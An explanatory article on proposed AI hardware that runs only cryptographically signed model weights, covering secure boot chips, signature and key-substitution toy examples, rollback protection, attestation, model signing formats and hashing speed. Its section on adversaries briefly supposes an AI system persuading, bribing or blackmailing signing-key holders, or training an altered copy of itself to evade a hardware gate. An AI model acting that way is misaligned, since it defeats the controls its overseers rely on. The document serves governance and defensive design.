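# Hardware that runs only signed AI models: boot chips, weight signatures and power gates

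## What the proposal is and what it is meant to stop

Signature-gated AI hardware is a proposed kind of AI chip that would run a model only if the model's files carried a valid cryptographic signature. When an administrator tried to load a model file of a hundred gigabytes or so onto a server with this hardware, a security chip beside the main processor would compute a fingerprint of the file and compare it with the signature supplied alongside. If they didn't match, the processor would get no signal to start and the model would not run, even if the administrator owned the machine and knew every password on it.

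No AI chip on the market is known to work like this, though some of the parts exist. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips contain a small security processor that starts from unchangeable code before any other firmware may run, according to the Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. NVIDIA also attaches signatures to models in NGC, its online catalogue, including a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. But the security processor deals with firmware, and checking a model's signature is left to the user, so the same chip will also run unsigned models.

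### Weights, hashes and signatures

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a neural network as billions or trillions of these numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the network scores well at some task. The weights are then stored in a file. Running the model means doing arithmetic on the weights and the user's input, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Anyone with the file and enough GPUs can run the model, and can usually fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The first software a chip runs is its firmware, low-level code that all its later software depends on.

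A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from the hash with a private key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Tiny numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model has three weights: 4, 9 and 2. As a toy hash, multiply each weight by its position, add the results and keep the remainder after division by 33:

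1×4 + 2×9 + 3×2 = 28.

The signer's private key is 7. The signer raises the file's hash, 28, to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19, which goes out with the file as its signature. The public key is 3. To check the file, a user raises 19 to the 3rd power, which gives 6,859, and divides by 33; the remainder is 28. The user then computes the file's hash, also gets 28, and accepts the file. If someone had changed the last weight from 2 to 3, the hash would be 31, which doesn't match the 28 from the signature, and the check would fail.

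This toy example gives no protection. A forger could find the private key by factoring 33, or substitute the weights 6, 8 and 2, which also hash to 28. Real hash functions produce values of 256 bits or more, and real keys are far larger than the one here, so no known method lets an ordinary computer carry out either attack in a practical amount of time.

The checker needs only the public key, which doesn't have to be secret. But if an attacker could replace that key with his own, the checker would accept anything he signed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 design for chips that need a licence to operate, deals with this by hardwiring the public keys into the circuit when the chip is made.

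### The three parts and the order in which they act

The proposal combines signed weights that may not change, a chip that checks signatures, and a gate that can keep the processor from working. They would act in this order:

1. The developer, or some approving body, signs the hash of the finished weights. From then on any alteration produces a different file, which needs a new signature.
2. When the server powers up, a boot chip checks the firmware, as such chips already do in servers, phones and game consoles. This matters because the firmware will carry out or supervise the later steps.
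3. When somebody loads a model, the security hardware hashes the weights and checks the signature against a public key that it already holds.
4. If the check succeeds, the gate opens. It may be a reset line, a clock, a power supply or a block on one particular function of the chip.

Altered firmware would open the gate for any model, so step 4 can be no more reliable than step 2. The chip must also compute with the same weights it checked, which is hard to ensure when the file is far larger than the security chip's memory.

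The rule that weights may not change suits a finished model, but training changes them at every step, so no signature made in advance can cover the result. Proposals for controlling training therefore tend to require signed permission to start a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, describes schemes in which a training run executes only after all required parties have signed.

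### Two proposals from 2026

Two informal posts from 2026 apply the idea directly to AI models. They propose much the same check to enforce nearly opposite policies, and neither is a worked-out engineering design.

The LessWrong post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* argues that AI agents are now capable enough to serve as tools for large cyberattacks, and that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones. It adds that open-weight models come without the monitoring a company can apply on its own servers. It proposes a GPU that refuses to load a model's tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) unless the model has a certificate of compliance with a safety standard, similar to the certificates websites use.

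The proposal acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. As a fallback, it would let only the original, published versions of models run, on the assumption that the laboratories built reasonable safeguards into them. Because this would stop researchers and hobbyists from running models they fine-tune for harmless purposes, the rule would apply only to dangerously powerful models, for instance those at or above ASL-3 on Anthropic's scale of safety levels. But a GPU cannot easily determine from a model's weights how dangerous the model is, so somebody would have to certify the weak models too, or the chip would have to use a crude measure such as size.

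The post suggests putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source driver software. A commenter replied that it would be better in the chip itself, the way Apple's chips block software Apple has not signed. The author also reports having built a proof of concept on SEV-SNP, a trusted execution environment in AMD's server processors. Such an environment is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The author considers the larger unanswered question to be why NVIDIA would build in a feature that limits what its customers can run.

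Andre Kramer, who writes on Substack as andrekramermsc, calls his scheme "Verified Open Weights". Advanced chips would compute a checksum of a model's weights before running them, and would refuse to run or train the model unless its weights, and any later changes to them, had been published. Several parties, for example a quorum of three, would have to agree to any further training. Kramer worries about secret development and the concentration of power. He regards both corporate promises and central licensing as single points of failure, and wants advanced AI to be open to inspection by design.

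Under these rules, a closed commercial model with a safety certificate would run on the LessWrong post's GPUs but not on Kramer's, while a powerful open-weight model that had failed certification would run only on Kramer's. Kramer's chips would even run a copy with its safeguards removed, as long as whoever removed them published the result. The LessWrong poster raised the related objection that closed models can be safer because their makers monitor how people use them, which is how Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that its operators had split into innocent-looking tasks. Another reader asked about the risk of making all weights public. Kramer answered that publicly accessible need not mean equally accessible to everyone, and that the scheme could start by just confirming that an open model in use is the one its developer published. That limited version is much more feasible, but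 it does not address secret training.

### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea is older than either post. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for research into secure AI hardware with built-in access restrictions, and suggested chips from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original. In June 2023 porby, in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, proposed that GPUs accept only signed drivers. porby was more optimistic about incentives than the 2026 LessWrong author. He or she thought NVIDIA would probably not oppose even onerous rules if they strengthened its position against competitors.

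The closest early match came a month later, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that it may be possible to require hardware to check each piece of software before running it (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He focused on hardware because policing the spread of software seemed to him essentially impossible, while only a handful of producers can make high-end chips. At first the check could be as simple as looking for an authorised producer's signature. Later, the software would come with a proof of its own safety that the hardware could verify, which would remove the need for a licensing authority. He described this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only what is known to be safe. That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he added that the aim was to prevent both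 accidental and deliberate deployment of unsafe systems.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took up the second half of Russell's idea. They imagined data-centre GPUs that would run an AI program only if a mathematical proof certified that it was safe. They expected that the programs that passed would generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. A signature on a file of weights is much easier to obtain than such a proof, but it establishes only that the holder of a key signed that exact file.

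Other versions would require signatures on something else. An undated contribution to the forum thread *Share AI Safety Ideas* proposes GPU firmware with updatable blacklists and whitelists of models. *Governing the Hardware Substrate*, also an undated forum post, proposes that large jobs run only under signed "compute leases". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) has the most general design, which would put a guarantee processor and an AI chip together in a tamper-proof enclosure. Its firmware could enforce many rules, such as allowing a model to run only with particular safeguards in place.

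### What the check is meant to stop

These proposals have different goals, and a signature on the weights does not serve them equally well.

The proposal is best suited to blocking tampered models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples, for under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. A model altered this way would no longer match the developer's signature. But Qi and colleagues also succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. A company that routinely signed its customers' fine-tuned models would also sign the compromised ones.

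Blocking unapproved models requires more than an integrity check, since an unapproved model may be intact. Somebody has to decide which models to approve, and the chip has to reject everything else. A blacklist of hashes would not work, because a trivial change to one weight gives the file a new hash that isn't on the list, while leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged. A whitelist avoids this weakness, but it also blocks every harmless model that nobody has submitted for approval.

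Disabling stolen or smuggled chips requires a different mechanism from checking model signatures. Gomes reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A signature check would have hindered the buyers little, because they could still have run any approved open-weight model. A licence tied to the individual chip would stop it from working once the licence expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a milder measure, location checks, which would let owners show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

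A signature check doesn't stop a stolen copy of a signed model from running, because the copy still carries a valid signature. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) instead proposes tying the model to particular chips, so that it runs badly or not at all on any other.

The last goal is to prevent an approved model from being altered, whether by people or by itself. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want data centres to be able to prove that nobody has altered or sabotaged the workloads they host. Checking the weights as they load is not enough, because they could change in memory afterwards. The hardware would also have to block writing to them or repeat the check. An AI system with enough access to its server might also train a modified copy of itself instead of changing its own weights. A gated chip would reject the copy,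 but an older chip without a gate would run it.

### Who the adversary is

How strong the check must be depends on whether it is meant to stop an outside intruder, the operator who administers the machine, the owner of the chip, a state, or the AI system itself.

An intruder who replaces the weights with a doctored version over the network has no signing key and no physical access to the hardware. The owner and the operator want the signature check to work and will help maintain it. A check in ordinary software may be enough, at least until the intruder gains administrator rights and can switch it off.

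A check in CUDA is weak because an operator who wants to run a forbidden model already has the rights needed to change the software. The LessWrong post predicts that new GPUs will need recent versions of the driver, so nobody could avoid the check by keeping an old one. An operator could still patch the new driver, but the signed drivers that porby proposed would prevent this if the chip itself verified them.

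A chip's owner can also take it to a laboratory and work on it unobserved, with no deadline. Existing trusted execution environments do not adequately protect against this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls research into tamper-proofing essential if these environments are to withstand people with unsupervised physical access. In a large data centre the owner and the operator are often the same company, so a design that protects only against remote administration may not stop either of them.

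States have more money than any company, and they can also interfere before a chip is finished. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) aim for verification that works even against states determined to conceal violations, and they list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for security features built into chips. Tamper-proofing does not protect against a flaw that the manufacturer put there. A state may also hold the keys, giving it the power to shut down other people's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

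An AI system cannot open a chip, which makes it in one way the weakest of these adversaries, but Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that would hold against a superintelligent one. They expect artificial general intelligence to match the best human hackers and to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of a safeguard. If they are right, an AI system could get a signature from someone who holds the key, and the check would pass even if the hardware had no flaws. They also point out a drawback of one common defence, a chip that erases its keys or destroys itself when it detects tampering. This hinders an owner who wants to get past the check, but it also lets someone who only wants to disable the chips do so by tampering with them.

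## How a boot chip decides whether a processor may start

The firmware check is the one part of a signature-gated AI chip that computer makers already build in large numbers. A small, simple processor checks the signature on the main processor's firmware, and the main processor runs nothing until the check succeeds. Google's servers, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Apple's phones all have some version of this.

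*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how an ordinary server starts in four steps. A management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, releases the main processor from reset, a state in which it executes nothing. The processor then reads its firmware from a flash memory chip. The firmware sets up the hardware and loads a program called the boot loader, which loads the operating system. Without signatures, each program runs the next one without checking it. The flash chip has to be rewritable so that the manufacturer can fix bugs, but an intruder with enough access can rewrite it too. Malicious firmware starts before the operating system, survives a reinstallation and can hide from security programs that run later. Something other than the firmware therefore has to check it before its first instruction runs.

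### Google's Titan chip

Titan is a low-power microcontroller that Google puts on servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google designed the first ones in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, a server with a Titan chip starts like this:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset. Meanwhile Titan's own small processor runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.
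2. Titan tests all its memory, including the read-only part, for signs of tampering.
3. The read-only code checks the signature on Titan's own firmware and, if it is valid, loads that firmware.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the main processor's firmware. The main processor cannot read the flash chip until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the main processor from reset, and it boots.

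The main processor's firmware may then start further programs, and it can send Titan a record of what they were.

Titan has to check its own firmware because that firmware is rewritable too. Google could have avoided this step by putting everything in read-only memory, but then it could never have fixed a bug. In the design it chose, only the code that checks the first signature has to be right for the life of the chip.

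Titan sits on the SPI bus, the wires between the main processor and the flash chip. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains this choice by comparing Titan with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip common in PCs. A TPM typically sits beside that path, where it stores keys and responds to commands. An attacker can bypass it until the machine needs something only the TPM can release, such as the key to an encrypted disk. The processor cannot bypass Titan this way, because it gets its firmware through Titan. Titan can also check the firmware without analyzing what it does. The flash chip may contain closed code from Intel, for example, but Google knows what the contents should be and can reject anything else.

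Titan's second connection, to the board's reset and power logic, lets it control the order in which components start. This reduces the chance that a malicious device alters something after Titan has checked it and before the processor uses it. Titan can also put the board back into reset at any time and hold it there. This ability is close to the gate that the AI proposals need, although Google built it to protect firmware.

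McCune and Altherr, who worked on the project at Google, report that it succeeded but took extra engineering work. The SPI bus was not meant to have a chip in the middle, so Google had to run it more slowly to give Titan time to react. To keep the slow checks from delaying a restart, Google stored two copies of the firmware, which takes about twice the flash memory. Titan could then write and verify a new copy while the server ran on the old one. Plug-in cards were harder, because a card must start quickly enough to answer when the server looks for its devices, and the slower bus left little time to spare. The reset connection also required larger changes to the board than the flash wiring did.

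Google Cloud mentions machine-learning accelerators among the processors that Titan might be paired with, but some Google AI chips may not have a Titan chip. On accelerators that do, Titan checks the firmware, not the models that run on them.

Google also owns the servers that Titan protects, and it controls the signing keys. If the owner is the adversary, a separate chip is much less secure, because someone with the right tools could rewire the connections around it or drive the reset line directly. Google Cloud acknowledges that standard TPM installations can be vulnerable to devices inserted into their wiring, and says newer Titan designs counter this with roots of trust built into other chips.

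Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that Microsoft, Google and AMD announced in 2022 and NVIDIA later joined, takes the same approach. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that it takes up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre chip, so space is hardly an obstacle to including it. The manufacturer can restrict a device to authentic firmware, and the owner can restrict it further to firmware he has authorised. A model gate would need the manufacturer's restriction, since an owner who wants to run a forbidden model won't restrict himself.

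### The two firmware checks on NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA added firmware protection to its GPUs over several generations. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller, the CEC, on the board.

In the product brief for its H100 PCIe card, NVIDIA (2022) lists secure boot with the CEC as a supported feature but does not explain it. NVIDIA (2024) explains in the brief for a later card, the H100 NVL, that the CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before it lets the GPU boot from them. The CEC can also block old firmware and reject signing keys that NVIDIA has revoked. Administrators can use it to update the firmware over a management channel, without going through the server's operating system.

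Some boards have no CEC. NVIDIA offered versions of six Ampere cards, including the 80-gigabyte A100, without the chip because of a severe shortage, according to its customer notice *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. The GPU contains another root of trust, so these versions kept secure boot and protection against old firmware, but they lost key revocation, firmware attestation and updates over the management channel. Source Code, a reseller, also lists an H100 card without the CEC (*NVIDIA H100 GPU Computing Accelerator*). A model gate that relied on this chip would therefore not cover some of the hardware already in use.

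In Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the built-in root of trust is the security processor mentioned earlier, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It starts as soon as the GPU has power, whatever the server's main processor is doing. The Linux kernel documentation describes the chain that follows:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the driver, the software on the server that operates the GPU, waits.
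2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a piece of firmware called the FMC. The message also contains a hash, a signature and a public key.
3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks and starts GSP-RM, the firmware on another processor in the GPU that handles much of the GPU's day-to-day management.

On the earlier Ampere GPUs, the driver had to coordinate several processors and stages of firmware to reach the same point. In the newer design it mostly delivers files. A server's owner could modify the driver to withhold the firmware or send a bad copy, but the FSP would refuse to start the bad copy. Software that the owner controls can safely deliver a file for checking, as long as something he doesn't control checks it. The same condition would apply to the model check that *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level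 Of GPUs?* suggests putting in CUDA.

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, describes boards that have both a CEC and an FSP. The CEC starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware, and then the FSP's read-only code authenticates it again. One poster asked why the CEC was necessary if the FSP could authenticate the firmware itself. A reply said that the CEC controls the flash chip and any updates to it, so it makes sense for the CEC to check the chip's contents too. The CEC can also report on those contents without help from the GPU.

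Two checks are harder to defeat than one, especially if different companies control them. McCune and Altherr recommended using Titan with Intel's Boot Guard partly because an insider at one company could not get past the other company's check. NVIDIA designed both the CEC arrangement and the FSP, so the two don't offer the same protection against an insider at NVIDIA.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that only firmware signed by NVIDIA can run during the GPU's boot, and that the hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset. If this is true, NVIDIA could put a model check into the firmware and the owner could not remove it. But attackers have broken similar boot chains, so the manufacturer's description does not prove that this one is secure.

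### Why the chip must already hold a key

In the second step of the FSP's chain, the public key arrives in the same message as the firmware. The key alone can't show that the firmware is genuine, because an attacker could substitute his own key.

The toy signatures from earlier show how the swap would work. The genuine signer's public key was 3, used with division by 33. Suppose an attacker has written malicious firmware whose hash is 9. He doesn't have the genuine private key, so he makes his own pair, with a private key of 27 and a public key of 3, both used with division by 55. He raises 9 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 4. He sends the chip this 4 as the signature, along with his public key and the divisor 55. The chip raises 4 to the 3rd power, which gives 64, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 9. This matches the hash, so the check succeeds. If the chip had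 used the genuine key and divided by 33, the remainder would have been 31 and the check would have failed.

The simplest defence is to build the whole key into the chip. Another is to store only a hash of the key, for instance in fuses, which are tiny links on the chip that the manufacturer can blow once and nobody can restore. The full key can then come with the firmware, and the chip accepts it only if its hash matches the stored one. This saves space on the chip, because the main number in a 3,072-bit RSA key, the kind the FSP uses, takes up 384 bytes, while a SHA-384 hash takes up 48.

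The Linux kernel documentation does not explain how the FSP recognises NVIDIA's key, but the FSP must have some way to do so if Nertney and Mandakolathur are right that the GPU rejects firmware from anyone but NVIDIA. A chip that checked models would also need a way to recognise the signer's key. If each model came with a certificate, the chip could verify the certificate only by tracing it back to a key it already held, and whoever controlled that key would control which models could run.

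### Old firmware with a valid signature

A firmware signature stays valid after somebody finds a bug in the firmware. Suppose version 5 of a GPU's firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker skip a later check. The manufacturer fixes the flaw and signs version 6. An attacker who still has a copy of version 5 can put it back on the flash chip, and it will still pass the signature check.

Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Each firmware version has a number in its signed part, and the chip's fuses store the lowest number it will accept. When version 6 is in place, the chip blows another fuse, which raises the counter from 5 to 6. If the attacker then restores version 5, the signature is valid but the number is too low, so the chip refuses to boot. The attacker can't relabel the old firmware as version 6, because changing the number would invalidate the signature.

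NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes a mechanism of this kind for its automotive chips. For data-centre hardware, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, but it doesn't specify whether fuses enforce this. The counter doesn't have to rise with every release. Google raises the security version number of Titan's firmware only when a release fixes a vulnerability.

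The counter does nothing on a machine that has never received the new version, so an owner who wants to exploit the flaw in version 5 can buy a chip that still has it and never update. Google's Titan can prove to the rest of the network which security version it is running, so the network can treat an outdated machine differently. That works for servers that need Google's network, but an owner who runs a chip outside such a network can ignore the check.

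A counter also doesn't help against someone who has stolen the signing key, since they can sign their own firmware and call it version 7. The manufacturer then has to revoke the key, but the Ampere cards without a CEC lost key revocation, among other functions.

### Blocking and reporting

Everything described so far is secure boot, which stops the machine if a check fails. Measured boot only keeps a record. Each stage hashes the next stage before starting it and stores the hash where later software cannot erase it. The machine starts even if nobody has seen that hash before. With attestation, the device signs these records and sends them to someone else, who decides what to do about them.

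A report is useful only if its recipient can tell that a genuine device produced it. During manufacture, each Titan chip generates a secret with its own random-number generator and burns it into fuses. The machine that programs the chip collects a matching public key for a database at Google but never receives the secret. The whole process takes place in a secure room with nobody in it. Nertney writes that every H100 GPU also has a private key burned into its fuses, and that NVIDIA destroys all other copies during manufacture. The customer has to trust that NVIDIA does this, whereas Titan's secret has no other copies to destroy.

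Titan derives its working keys from the secret and a hash of its firmware, so a different firmware version produces different keys. Savagaonkar and Porter explain that after fixing a bug in the firmware, Google can issue new certificates that only the repaired version can use. A chip with the old firmware could then no longer be mistaken for an up-to-date one.

When a customer wants to check an NVIDIA GPU through the company's online service, the exchange runs roughly as follows, according to Nertney:

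1. The customer's software picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts this number into a report with its measurements and signs the report.
3. The service confirms that the signature leads back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates involved.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values for that GPU model and driver version.

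The random number prevents an attacker from recording a good report and resending it after changing the firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the result includes a field for whether secure boot is on, so a reporting system can also reveal that a blocking system is switched off. Nertney's list of threats includes basic physical attacks, such as devices that read the signals on the wires between chips, but leaves out sophisticated ones.

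An unfamiliar hash may only mean that somebody installed an update early. With attestation, an administrator can investigate while the server keeps running, whereas secure boot takes the server out of service. But an attestation report has an effect only if somebody who receives it can withhold something. Google's servers gain or lose access to network resources depending on whether their software passes verification, and a cloud customer can decline to send private data to a GPU that fails. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, the GPU doesn't run CUDA programs until the customer, after checking the report, marks it as ready.

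A company that runs a forbidden model on its own chips doesn't need anyone to accept its attestation reports, so it can choose not to send them. Attestation could still support a law or contract that required regular reports, since a missing report would then be a violation that an inspector could follow up. A chip that is supposed to refuse the model without outside supervision has to use the blocking kind of check.

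### From firmware to applications

The chain of signatures can continue past the firmware. On a server with the standard form of secure boot, the motherboard stores certificates from operating system makers. As Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, the firmware checks the boot loader against these certificates and halts if the signature is missing, invalid or revoked. Checks on the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the drivers follow. A bad signature on a driver may disable only that driver and leave the rest of the machine running.

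Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone's read-only memory contains Apple's root public key, which solves the problem of the supplied key. The read-only code uses this key to verify iBoot, the boot loader, and iBoot verifies the kernel. The cellular processor and the Secure Enclave, which protects passwords and other secrets, each have their own secure boot. If iBoot fails to load or fails verification, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

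The iPhone's kernel then applies similar rules to apps. It runs an app's code only if the signature leads back to a certificate that Apple issued. It checks this when the app runs, so installing a new app doesn't require restarting the phone. The commenter on the LessWrong proposal wanted this arrangement for GPUs. The iPhone shows that a manufacturer can enforce signatures on software that changes every week and comes from many thousands of developers.

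Apple's signing rule covers code, but model weights are data. After installation, a signed app can download a file of weights and run the model without Apple having signed the weights, just as it can open a photograph. Requiring signatures for weights would be a new policy, even on the iPhone.

The gap between what the boot chip checks and what a model gate would have to check is even larger on a GPU. The firmware memory on an H100 NVL holds 8 megabits, or one megabyte. The card has 94 gigabytes of memory for models and other data, and the signed copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would need at least two such cards. The firmware also stays the same between resets, while an operator can switch models without a reset. The CEC and the FSP finish their start-up checks before any weights arrive, and neither examines the model.

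## Signing model weights and keeping them unchanged

Since the firmware checks don't cover the weights, the weights need their own signature. Some companies already sign the models they publish, using the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

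### The signature format

A model usually comes as a folder. Besides the weights, which may fill several files, it contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers that the network can process. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature:

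1. The signing tool hashes every file.
2. It writes a list, called a manifest, of the files and their hashes.
3. It signs the list and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

To check the model, a user's software first verifies the signature on the list. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed hashes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example with a small IBM model, Granite 3.2. After someone deletes the model's configuration file, the check fails, even though the weights are unchanged.

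A signed list of file hashes lets users check only the files they need and confirm that those files belong to the same version of the model. If each file had a separate signature instead, an attacker could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A single hash of the whole folder would prevent this, but users would have to read every file to check one. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, notes that being able to check files individually helps when a website offers the same model in several file formats and the user wants only one.

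The list protects only the files on it. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, an open-source signing library, a signer can leave out files such as the README. Leaving out a README is harmless, but a chip that relied on these lists would need a rule about which files they must include. Otherwise an operator could replace a configuration file that the signer had left out.

OMS also lets signers use a plain key pair, a company certificate or a self-signed certificate. Or they can log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receive a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, which records the signing in a public log. As with firmware, whoever checks the model must decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

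### What the signature proves and who checks it

A valid signature shows who vouched for the files, but not whether the model is accurate, fair or safe. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, recalls that in the SolarWinds attack, malicious software went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature.

If the developer signs the weights only on publication, a dishonest employee can alter them between training and publication, and the signature will cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again on publication. Google acknowledges in its announcement of the library's first stable version that even an early signature is no use if the attacker controlled the training computers.

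NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google has tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its website for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This makes it harder to pass off a model as Meta's, but it doesn't reveal whether someone altered the model before upload.

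Checking signatures is voluntary. To check one, a user of NVIDIA's catalogue has to download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run a command-line tool. Many users probably don't bother. *Sign Your Weights* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes companies that verify every software package they install but load gigabytes of downloaded weights onto their servers without checking a signature or a hash.

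A company can make the check automatic on its own servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early add-on for Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. The add-on runs a check before the program that uses the model, and blocks the program if the check fails. But it acts only on programs with a particular label, so an administrator can avoid the check by omitting the label. Forcing an administrator to accept the check requires hardware, which the next section discusses.

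### One long hash or a tree of hashes

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 works through the file from beginning to end, mixing each block with the result so far, and produces a 32-byte output. To check any part of the file against that output, a computer has to read the whole terabyte again. It also can't hash the second half until it has finished the first.

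A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids both problems. The software cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The developer signs this final hash, called the root.

Four pieces are enough to show how this works. Suppose their hashes are 5, 12, 20 and 7. As a toy rule for combining two hashes, add the left one to twice the right one and keep the remainder after division by 33:

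- The first pair gives 5 + 2×12 = 29.
- The second pair gives 20 + 2×7 = 34, which leaves 1.
- Together they give the root, 29 + 2×1 = 31.

Suppose a chip has only the third piece and the signed root. It hashes the piece and gets 20. Someone supplies the hash of the fourth piece, 7, and the combined hash of the first two, 29. The chip combines 20 with 7 to get 1, then 29 with 1 to get 31, which matches the root. If someone had altered the third piece so that its hash was 21, the chip would have got 0 instead. The chip doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the other hashes, because with a real hash function nobody can find false ones that produce the right root.

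For the one-terabyte model, 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes) is a reasonable piece size, which divides the file into 238,419 pieces. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so reaching the root takes 18 levels, since 17 would cover only 131,072 pieces. To check one piece on its own, a chip needs that piece and 18 other hashes, which total 576 bytes. This takes a few megabytes of memory, or less if the chip hashes the piece as it arrives.

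For a small security chip, the tree is a better choice than a signed list of hashes. A list of all 238,419 hashes would also work, but it would take up 7.6 megabytes, and the chip would have to read all of it once to verify the signature. Sigstore's library can split large files and list a hash for each part. One-gigabyte parts would shrink the list to 32 kilobytes, but the chip would have to read a full gigabyte to check any of the data in a part.

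### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of its tool. Checking Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model, took about two minutes on a machine with 2 virtual processors. On a machine with 48, it took 11.8 seconds, or 1.8 seconds when the tool hashed one-gigabyte parts of the file in parallel. A 14-gigabyte model has only about 14 such parts, so most of the 48 processors were idle. A one-terabyte model would use all 48 if the disks delivered data fast enough.

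*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU. It loads the model into GPU memory and divides it into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Each GPU thread hashes one block, and the threads then combine the hashes in a tree. A one-terabyte model would need 122 million blocks and a tree with 27 levels, but GPUs work best on a very large number of small tasks.

One difficulty was that PyTorch, the software that loads the model, scatters the network's layers across the GPU's memory. The simplest solution was to copy them into one continuous stretch, but this needed twice the memory. Gan and Ghodsi got better results with a table of addresses that let each thread find its block in place. For GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 gigabytes, this method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

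An NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-3 up to 269 times as fast as a conventional processor did. The speedup with SHA-256 was smaller, at most 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

The table applies these rates to one terabyte. The last row assumes the 269-fold gain applies to the slowest processor run Gan and Ghodsi report, which took 26 seconds.

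| Hardware | Measured or derived time | Same rate for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 virtual processors (Sigstore) | 14 GB in about 2 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 48 virtual processors, file not split (Sigstore) | 14 GB in 11.8 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, parts in parallel (Sigstore) | 14 GB in 1.8 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Workstation processor (Gan and Ghodsi) | 8.6 GB in up to 26 seconds | up to 50 minutes |
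| RTX A6000 GPU (Gan and Ghodsi) | 8.6 GB in about 0.1 seconds | 11 seconds |

A one-terabyte model wouldn't fit on one A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory. If the model were split across 25 of these cards, hashing it would take about half a second, because each card could hash its own 40 gigabytes at the same time.

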